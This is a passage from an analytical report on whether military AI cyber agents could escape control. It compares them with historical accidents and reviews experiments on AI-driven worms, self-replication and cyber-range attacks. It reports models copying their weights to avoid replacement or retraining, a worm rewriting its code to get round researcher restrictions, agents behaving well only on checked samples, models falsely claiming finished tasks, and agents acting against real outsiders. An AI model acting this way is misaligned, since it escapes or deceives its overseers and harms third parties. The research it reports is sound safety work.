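None of these programs could adapt, and one that could might spread further. WannaCry could enter only computers that had one particular flaw, and registering a single web address stopped most of its spread. Stuxnet did little on computers without the right Siemens software. An AI agent that met a patched computer could look for another way in, and if a researcher found its off switch, the agent might notice and remove the switch. Experiments, including some with AI-driven worms, can test whether current systems are able to do this.

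A large AI model would be harder to spread than Stuxnet because of its size. Stuxnet took up about half a megabyte, and a 500-gigabyte model is a million times bigger. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, Stuxnet takes 0.04 seconds to send and the model takes 11 hours. Few if any of the 100,000 computers that Stuxnet infected could have run such a model, so their number is no guide to how many copies of a large AI system might survive.

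The theft of EternalBlue is a closer parallel than the spread of any of the worms, because a thief has to move an exploit or a model's weights only once. Stolen weights would be worse in one respect, because no patch would stop them from working, whereas EternalBlue lost much of its value as people patched their computers. The thief would still need suitable chips, which a rival state would probably have.

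An agent might also be easier to restrain than a worm, in principle. Stuxnet's makers had to decide in advance how it would recognise its target and when it would stop. The makers of an agent could tell it to avoid hospitals, or to delete itself if it got outside the enemy's networks, and it might apply such instructions to situations they had not foreseen. But for this to work, the agent would have to follow the instructions reliably for as long as it ran, on networks where nobody could check that it did.

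Even the worst of these cases fell far short of a global catastrophe, and researchers have not tied large numbers of deaths to any of the four programs. The cases are evidence that states lose control of cyber weapons and that the weapons can survive after that, but not that an escaped program can kill on a large scale.

### The operations nobody heard about

These cases are famous because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often state cyber weapons spread beyond their targets or are stolen. An operation that stayed inside its target and ended quietly would probably never become public.

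*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes an earlier version of Stuxnet that was in use by November 2007 and tried to damage the centrifuges by closing valves. It was better contained than its successors because it spread only when people shared infected project files for Siemens control software. Someone uploaded a sample to a public virus-checking service that year, but Langner says nobody recognised it as malicious until six years later, and then only because researchers had studied the more conspicuous later versions.

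Flame's operators mostly succeeded in recalling the spying program after researchers found it in 2012. Flame copied itself only when they told it to, and they sent a delete command to the infected computers they could still reach.

Estimating how often such weapons escape requires knowing how many there have been. Langner wrote in 2013 that roughly 30 nations had offensive cyber programmes. The Washington Post reported the same year, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that American intelligence agencies had carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. With only a handful of known escapes in a decade, the risk per operation seems low, but it could be much higher for software that copies itself, which most of those operations probably did not use.

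The missing cases could also bias the estimate in the other direction. A program that escaped but did nothing noticeable would be missing from the public record, just like one that never escaped. Stuxnet's later version ran for about a year before anyone identified it. An ESET researcher noted in SecurityWeek that Stuxnet had caused a tiny number of infections compared with Conficker, a worm that had infected millions of computers. A rarer program, or one that did less damage, might have stayed hidden for much longer.

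## Accidents in secret weapons programmes and automated weapons

A government can hide the cause of an accident even when it kills dozens of people in a large city. In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. People usually catch this livestock disease through the skin, but the victims had inhaled it. The spores came from Compound 19, a military site in the city that produced anthrax. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines then ran as usual for several hours.

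Nobody knows exactly how many people died, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* gives 77 confirmed cases of inhaled anthrax and 68 deaths in 43 days, from a release that may have contained only a few milligrams of spores.

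Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. They had a strong reason to lie, because the Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* notes that the convention prohibited all offensive work with biological agents. American officials suspected a leak by 1980 but couldn't prove it, and Soviet doctors were still telling the meat story when they visited the United States in 1988. Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, admitted as Russian president in 1992 that the military was responsible.

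The best evidence came two years later, when the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues published *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They talked to survivors and victims' families to find out where each patient had been during the day in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from the compound to the southern edge of the city. Further along the same line, livestock had died in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, a match that contaminated meat would not explain.

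The map doesn't show why the spores got out. The filter story is best known from a 1999 memoir by Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Alibek was not there, and he dates the mistake to the previous Friday.

Nobody could recall the spores once they were in the wind, but the outbreak ended within weeks because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. An AI system able to copy itself could keep spreading after its release, as a virus does.

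### The influenza outbreak of 1977

H1N1, a type of influenza virus, disappeared from the human population in 1957. It reappeared in northeastern China in May 1977, and then in the Soviet Union and around the world. Its genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. Influenza viruses mutate as they pass between people, so a virus that had circulated unnoticed for 27 years would have changed a great deal. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* concludes that the virus had been in storage and most likely escaped in a laboratory accident or from a trial of a live vaccine.

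Two further pieces of evidence point to a vaccine trial. Some of the 1977 viruses grew poorly at higher temperatures, a trait that vaccine makers breed into weakened live viruses. In 2004 the virologist Peter Palese wrote that the outbreak was thought to have come from trials in the Far East that exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus. His source was a personal communication from a Chinese colleague, C. M. Chu, so the claim is second-hand.

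Chinese scientists who described the first cases in 1978 ruled out a laboratory source. They said the laboratories concerned had either never kept the virus or not worked with it for a long time, but that claim rests on the laboratories' own word. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* says that nobody has confirmed the theories about a frozen sample. The genetic evidence for storage is strong, but it can't show whose freezer the virus came from or how it got out. There is no good evidence that anyone meant it as a weapon.

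The illness was mostly mild and mainly affected people too young to have been exposed to H1N1 before 1957. An often-repeated estimate of 700,000 deaths worldwide is very rough. The virus's descendants circulated for more than 30 years, until a new H1N1 virus displaced them in 2009. If the virus did come from a laboratory or a trial, this is the closest any known accident has come to the release scenario. The virus copied itself, outlasted every effort to control it and may have killed nearly enough people to meet the Maas threshold. However, a large AI model needs scarce hardware, unlike a virus, which can copy itself in almost any human body.

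### Friendly aircraft shot down by Patriot missiles

The Patriot air defence system killed three American and British airmen during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, although it never left its crews' reach. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

In late March a Patriot battery's computer misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have identified it to the battery as friendly, had failed. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators found that the crew followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense". FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the British Ministry of Defence faulted those procedures, including the criteria for classifying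 targets, and the crew's training.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how a second aircraft was lost on 2 April. He is an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. The events were:

1. After the Tornado was lost, commanders put the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before they fired. The system itself stayed in automatic mode.
2. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
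3. The officer in charge gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He only wanted to prepare.
4. In automatic mode, a ready launcher engages any threat the system has identified, so the first available one fired.
5. The missile's own sensor searched for the ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

The launchers worked as designed, but the officer did not know or had forgotten what his order would do. The loss of the Tornado is a less clear-cut example because equipment also failed.

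The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same period, more than 4,500 for each enemy missile. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on only about one flight in 20,000, but two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. A cyber agent looking for a few military computers on networks full of civilian ones would have the same problem, because even a very low error rate could produce many wrong targets.

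In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers of relying on automation in air defence. In the years that followed, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training. After the shootings, a member of the team that investigated them told Hawley that his paper had predicted everything that happened. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) adds that tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but that the crews' training didn't cover this.

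After the second shooting, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and the units launched no more missiles in that war. Commanders could do this because they were still in contact with every battery.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, so their parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure quickly leads to the next and leaves people little time to respond. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses his theory to explain the Patriot shootings.

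His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off the pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. Each fault was ordinary, but nobody had planned for the combination, and the operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

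An AI agent on a large network has both features, since it can affect machines its makers don't know about and act faster than they can read its logs. However, Perrow's theory does not predict how often accidents will happen. Two disasters with yearly chances of one in ten and one in 10,000 are both inevitable given enough time, but the second has only about a 1 percent chance of happening in a century.

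High-reliability theory gives more reason for hope. Its supporters studied organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines. *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that these supporters credit a culture that defers to expertise and learns from failures, and a structure that can shift decisions up or down the ranks as needed. Some scholars have proposed the same approach for autonomous weapons.

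Carrier crews, though, practise constantly and find out at once when a landing goes wrong. An organisation that keeps a dangerous AI system contained would get little practice at handling an escape. Learning also depends on people reporting mistakes, and the Soviet authorities concealed theirs after Sverdlovsk. *Machine Failing* argues that both theories take too narrow a view of accidents with military software, and that flaws in how the military buys and develops it also contribute. Patriot fits this criticism, since Hawley traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

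### Sagan's test on American nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal. He found a long list of near misses, even though the arsenal should have been an easy case for high-reliability theory. The military had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident.

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm sent pilots to their nuclear-armed fighters. They were about to take off when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

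Safety measures could also add new dangers. The Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that the crew could report whether the radar had survived an attack. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from Thule air base carrying four hydrogen bombs. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium over the ice. If the bomber had hit the radar, or if one of the bombs had caused a nuclear explosion, commanders might have thought the Soviet Union had attacked.

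Sagan concluded that the evidence supported Perrow's theory more strongly. He also found that officials had often explained away near misses or kept them from people who could have learned from them. But none of the near misses led to a nuclear explosion, which is also evidence that safeguards worked, though it is hard to say how much was luck.

### Autonomous weapons and the time it takes to stop them

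Scharre applies normal-accident theory to weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. He focuses on how much damage a faulty weapon could do before a person could correct it. This depends on how dangerous the weapon's task is, how fast and far it can act, how much ammunition it carries and how long a person takes to step in.

He compares weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target its operator has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself when it attacks, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long. If the same fault made both mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have far more chances to find a wrong target. A reusable drone with several missiles could hit many wrong targets in one flight.

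In each of these cases, the weapon stops doing damage when it hits something, runs out of ammunition or returns to base, but the cyber agents that Dubber and Lazar describe would have no such limit.

Scharre also worries that thousands of machines running the same software could make exactly the same mistake at the same moment, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. This would apply to copies of an AI model too, although the copies might also share a weakness that defenders could use against all of them. Scharre was reasoning from accidents with other technology, because few fully autonomous weapons existed in 2016.

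### Loss of control as a broken feedback loop

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety engineering to AI. STAMP, a model of accidents developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, such as a human operator, sends commands to a process and gets reports back from it. An accident happens when this loop fails to keep the process within safe limits, which is possible even if no part has broken.

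STPA is a way of using this model to look for dangers in advance. Analysts carry out four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw the loop of controllers, commands and reports.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. It might be missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, or cause the process not to carry out a safe one.

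In the F/A-18 case, the officer misunderstood what the system would do next and so gave an unsafe command, "Bring your launchers to ready."

Barrett and colleagues work through the loop and ask how an AI system inside the controlled process could cause each part to fail. The main factors they find are:

- **The controller's rules.** Safety limits may be missing or out of date, or people may relax them after a quiet period. Operators may depend on the AI too much to switch it off, or may simply be too slow.
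- **The controller's picture of the AI.** Operators may overestimate or underestimate its abilities, or not know that its goals differ from theirs. It may behave well only during tests.
- **The AI's own behaviour.** It may ignore a command that conflicts with its goals, or one that it judges harmful to the goals its operators gave it.
- **The connections.** Commands may arrive late and reports may be false. The AI might also reject a genuine command by treating the person who sent it as an impostor.

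The last possibility is especially awkward for a military system, because, like Perimeter, it would need to reject forged orders to stand down.

In a hypothetical example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots, while human controllers check samples of its work. In one scenario, the agent works out which chats the controllers will check and behaves well only on those, so they believe it is more reliable than it is. In another, the agent stops flagging a term it is required to flag, because it judges that the false alarms would overwhelm the staff. When the controllers correct this, they unknowingly make the system worse.

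Barrett and colleagues found the method straightforward to apply, but they did not test it on real accidents or compare it with other methods. The analysis leaves out systems with several interacting AI agents, AI that changes its own training, and people who deliberately undermine control, so it doesn't cover theft. It also gives no probabilities. It is most useful as a checklist for designers before anything goes wrong. Applying it to the 2026 incidents described in a later section would be a harder test.

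### What nuclear custody has that a file lacks

No nuclear weapon is known to have exploded by accident, which is the strongest evidence that armed forces can keep dangerous things under control. But the Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In one, a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single simple switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding.

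By itself, a record of 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion is limited evidence that such accidents are unlikely to cause one. If each accident independently had a 9 percent chance of causing an explosion, there would still be a 5 percent chance of getting through all 32 without one. The weapons' design and handling rules are a better reason for confidence. Engineers built later warheads so that a fire or crash should disable them, many weapons need a code before they will work, and no one may handle them alone.

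Some of these protections would carry over to an AI system. Two people could have to approve any copying of the weights, for example, and guards could search everyone who leaves the building. Others depend on a warhead being a physical object:

| | Nuclear warhead | AI model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a theft | Guards can count the warheads | The original stays in place after someone copies it |
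| Moving it | Heavy and radioactive | Fits on a small drive or travels over a network |
| Locking it | Codes and switches are part of the weapon | Encryption protects the stored file, but a computer normally has to decrypt it to run it |
| Making more | Requires scarce uranium or plutonium | Copying is almost free, though each running copy needs suitable chips |
| Normal use | Stays in storage | Has to run to be useful |

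Militaries can lose track even of nuclear warheads. In 2007 an American bomber crew mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and for about 36 hours nobody noticed that they were missing. The Air Force recovered all six and knew that there were no others to find, but someone who recovered a stolen copy of an AI model could not be sure that no other copies existed.

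The difference between how nuclear weapons and AI agents are normally used may matter even more. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so custody has mostly meant guarding, moving and maintaining the weapons. An armed force would want to use an AI agent every day and, for cyber operations, to connect it to other people's networks.

The nuclear programme also had secrets that people could copy, and it did not keep them nearly as well. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. The Soviet Union still needed four years and a huge industrial effort to make the plutonium and build the bomb, whereas a state that stole an AI model's weights could run the model as soon as it had enough chips.

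## Experiments on whether an AI system can spread and sustain itself

A thief with his own chips could run a stolen system on them, but a released system that nobody is looking after would have to find suitable machines, get into them and set up working copies of itself, which would then have to do the same. Researchers have tested these steps by instructing models to carry them out on isolated networks and rented machines.

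### An AI-driven worm on 33 machines

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to examine each machine, plan an attack on it and try something else if the plan fails. Unlike WannaCry, the worm does not depend on one flaw.

They released the worm on an isolated copy of a company network with 33 simulated computers, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices such as cameras. Each had at least one security weakness of a kind common in real companies, which the researchers had put there. The worm started as a single agent with no information about the network and got no human help after that. Its model was open-weight, meaning that the developer had published the weights, and small enough to run on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Guan and colleagues ran 15 trials of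 seven days each, with these average results:

| Stage | Machines | Share of all 33 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm correctly identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% | – |
| Worm took full control | 23.1 | 70% | 74% |
| Worm started a copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% | 88% |

The worm exploited 73.8 percent of the machines whose weakness it had identified, although the paper's introduction describes this figure as a share of the whole network. Copies made further copies for about five generations on average and seven at most.

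A single attempt to take over a machine succeeded 44 percent of the time. In most failures the worm's approach was right but its code was faulty. Other copies could make up for a failure by trying again. If every attempt had an independent 44 percent chance, at least one of three would succeed 82 percent of the time. But after a week of retries the worm had still not taken over about a quarter of the machines whose weakness it had found, so some of them must have been much harder to take over than others.

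Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm had access to published information about these flaws, including instructions for exploiting them, and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that can use a new flaw within days of its publication would leave defenders much less time to patch it than WannaCry did.

The worm spread slowly, however, taking about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network, whereas NotPetya crossed the Atlantic within hours. Each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Guan and colleagues think the slow spread gives defenders more time to respond, but they expect this advantage to shrink as models and chips improve.

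The network was also easy to attack. Every machine was vulnerable and reachable from every other, no security software was running, and nobody was trying to stop the worm. In a real company, it would have had to find the vulnerable machines among many patched ones. The researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding, so the trials don't show whether it could have stayed unnoticed for five days. They withheld parts of the design to avoid helping criminals, which also makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

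### Running without a central service

The worm's most important feature for the release scenario is that it does not need an AI company's servers. Guan and colleagues mention a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Those attackers depended on accounts that Anthropic could close. A worm that runs a published model on captured machines needs no such accounts, and the attacker doesn't pay for the computing power.

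The same holds for a state that has its own model. If it kept the model on its own servers and sent only small programs into enemy networks, it could stop the operation by turning off the servers, and the enemy could stop it by cutting the connection. Once captured machines run the model themselves, neither method would stop it.

In the 15 main trials, though, the captured machines did not run the model. Guan and colleagues had only 30 suitable chips, so all the trials shared them. Within each trial, every request to the model travelled back through the chain of infected machines to the first one. Disconnecting that machine would presumably have left every copy in the trial without a model, although Guan and colleagues describe the worm as having no single point of failure and designed it to switch between several captured machines that run the model.

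The researchers separately tested whether the worm could set up its own model, giving it full access to machines with suitable chips so that it did not have to break in. In 22 of 32 attempts (69 percent), it got the model working and started a copy of itself that used that model. When the copy could use a model running elsewhere, the worm succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts. If the 44 percent success rate for taking over a machine also applied to machines with such chips, an attempt that required both steps would succeed about 30 percent of the time.

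Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, calls an attack a "synthesized scenario" until someone observes all its steps together, even if researchers have demonstrated each step separately. There is good evidence that the worm can spread and that it can set up its own model, but the 15 trials did not measure the two together, so the combination is still a synthesized scenario by this definition.

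Guan and colleagues left one run out of their results because they had accidentally packed the test network's administrator passwords in with the worm, which then spread unusually fast. When they tried to stop all the copies by hand, they missed one, and it spread through the network again. Dubber and Lazar had argued that a single surviving copy could do this. The copy in this run did it even though the researchers owned every machine, but it had the passwords to help it. A later section covers engineering studies on how fast defenders would have to remove copies.

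### Tests of self-replication

Self-replication is the narrower task of setting up a working copy on another machine. Pan and colleagues (2025), at Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did this in 70 percent of attempts. Their paper's title claims self-replication "with no human intervention".

Other researchers accept the result but question how much it shows. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out that Pan and colleagues gave the agent direct access to the target machine. Guan and colleagues similarly class the work as replication in a controlled computing task, not as spread by breaking into other computers. Copying a large file and starting a program are routine system administration, and a model that can do both on a machine it is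 allowed to use may be unable to gain access to any other.

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) covers more of the problem. AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It divided replication into four abilities: getting hold of the weights, setting up copies on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and staying in place without coming back under human control. It then tested parts of each in 20 groups of tasks. The results were mixed:

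- **Passed.** Models could find their way around the websites of cloud computing companies, rent machines of the right size and make cryptocurrency payments. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money.
- **Failed.** No model passed an identity check of the kind that banks use, which required a convincing selfie and a matching forged identity card. Models also struggled to get weights past realistic defences and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

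The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups, but in only nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7 percent of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten tries about half the time. It suits an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but not one whose first failure sets off an alarm.

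However, some models may have been more capable than they appeared. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had not started, skip parts that seemed unethical, or refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. It also expected better image generators to make the identity check easier to pass.

AISI did not test the whole chain from start to finish. It argues that a model that fails a necessary part probably can't replicate on its own, but that passing every part would not prove that it can. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the success rate on its self-replication tests, which are simplified versions of the task, rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

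A military system might not need the abilities that models lacked. A worm that takes over other people's computers doesn't have to pay for them or prove its identity to a cloud company. In a deliberate release, the government could hand over the weights and rent the first machines itself. Of the tasks that models found difficult, a government could help least with staying in place, because that depends on what the defenders do later.

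### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues tested hacking and replication together. An agent had to break into a server, copy a model's weights and software onto it, and get the copy to answer questions. Open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI have no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead. Their results therefore show how well a strong model can install another model, which is not strictly self-replication.

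| Model doing the work | Working copies | Success when it did not refuse | Success counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% | 27% |

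The rates without refusals are the relevant ones for a military system, since a state could try to train its system not to refuse. Refusals made a large difference for some models. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, though Air and colleagues found that describing the task differently could often prevent refusals.

In Air and colleagues' tests, the main difficulty usually came after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 of its runs, but it copied the weights across in only eight and got the copy working in two. In Guan and colleagues' tests, most failures came at the break-in and few came afterwards. The results probably differ because Air and colleagues used very easy targets, while Guan and colleagues gave their worm purpose-built tools for installing copies. Neither success rate would therefore apply to a system that had to break into harder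 targets and install copies without such tools.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 9 percent of runs when started from a machine that an earlier run had set up, and in 6 percent when started one step further along. With one attempt at each step, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand tries, though copies that could retry would do much better.

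In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B was given a single initial instruction and spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it. Each server had a different weakness, which the model had to find on its own. A single demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but doesn't provide a success rate.

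Each server had one simple flaw and no defences, and stored login details where a real server rarely would. Each server also already had suitable chips, which few computers on the internet do. The researchers told each agent which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to spread in the real world is probably finding servers that have such chips, are reachable and are weak enough to break into, but they did not test whether agents could find them.

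### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI's tests on "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practising attacks, are better evidence of how well the strongest models can break into networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

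OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished the range in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put its score at three of ten and reported six of ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control systems that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts, which is a stronger sign of progress.

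Both ranges were undefended, and the models started with access to the network and were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a research company and has stronger security and no planted way through. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even allowing for luck, GPT-6.2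 Astra's 12 successes suggest a true success rate of at least 78 percent under these conditions.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, something AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

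Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended company. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no people were watching for intruders, and one of Windows' stronger protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The software also lacked the latest patches. A set-up error let the models reach internal systems from the start, so the test provides little evidence about getting in from outside. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But the centre added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

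Evidence on stealth is more limited. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports an average success rate of 52 percent for GPT-6 Astra on tasks that involve evading detection, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model was clearly better, however, at finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This does not contradict AISI's result, because Zero Energy lacked some of the protections that a fully hardened network would have.

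None of the ranges required a model to copy itself, and a model could solve all of them while its weights stayed on its developer's servers.

### Strong models and small ones

The strongest attackers in these experiments were not the models that copied themselves. Guan and colleagues' worm ran on a single chip, and the largest model that Air and colleagues copied took up about 119 gigabytes and needed two. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their best models. A 500-gigabyte model, which needs about eight chips, would take about four times as long to send as that Qwen model over the same connection. (The first experiments in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) test whether a model can write a program that trains its successor, but the models in them have at most 1.2 million parameters.)

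A state that wanted its system to spread would have to choose between a very capable model that few computers can run and a weaker one that many can. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre chips have shipped in four years, most of which can run the model their worm uses. But many of those chips are in large data centres, whose owners monitor who uses the chips.

The choice will get easier if small models keep improving. AISI found that open-weight models were catching up with the leading ones on its cyber tests, after trailing by 6 to 10 months in 2025. It warned that this does not predict whether they will match the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A state could also train a small model for the job instead of waiting for a published one. Neither Guan and colleagues nor Air and colleagues trained their models to spread, so a purpose-built model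 might do better than any they tested.

### Spreading unasked

In all these experiments, people told the system what to do. Guan and colleagues built a worm to spread, Air and colleagues ordered their agents to install copies, and AISI gave its models a network to attack. The results are evidence of ability, but they are not evidence that the systems tend to spread without instructions.

If a state orders the release, the system needs only the ability to spread and sustain itself, but to escape by its own actions it would also need some reason to leave. AISI's report on trends up to 2025 found no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to replicate, even though their scores on the self-replication tests had risen twelvefold.

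Air and colleagues summarise three experiments in which other researchers set up situations that led models to try to copy themselves. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when they learned that they would be replaced. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took steps to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a group of servers and put them under pressure to keep a service running, and more than half of the models tried to replicate.

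The last result is the most relevant to a military system because it resembles the earlier example of an agent that copies itself as a backup. The agent needs only a task that copying would help with and enough access to copy itself. But the researchers chose these situations to see whether they would lead to copying, so the percentages don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

In a middle case, people set the goal but do not tell the system to break limits to reach it. Guan and colleagues told their worm to spread, and on several occasions it rewrote its own code, without being told to, to get around restrictions they had built into it. The barriers that held were outside the simulated machines, where the worm could not change them.

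## Experiments on what removing safeguards does to a model's behaviour

A commander who asks for a model without refusals wants it to carry out orders that an ordinary model would decline. The change would not be worth making if it also made the model more likely to go beyond its orders. Public experiments have approached this question in two ways. AISI switched off the classifiers around commercial models and observed the models' behaviour. Other researchers changed the models themselves, by training them on bad behaviour or reducing their refusals.

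### Tests with a live internet connection

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. Seven models attacked two simulated networks to find a protected piece of data. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities, and given the models internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise.

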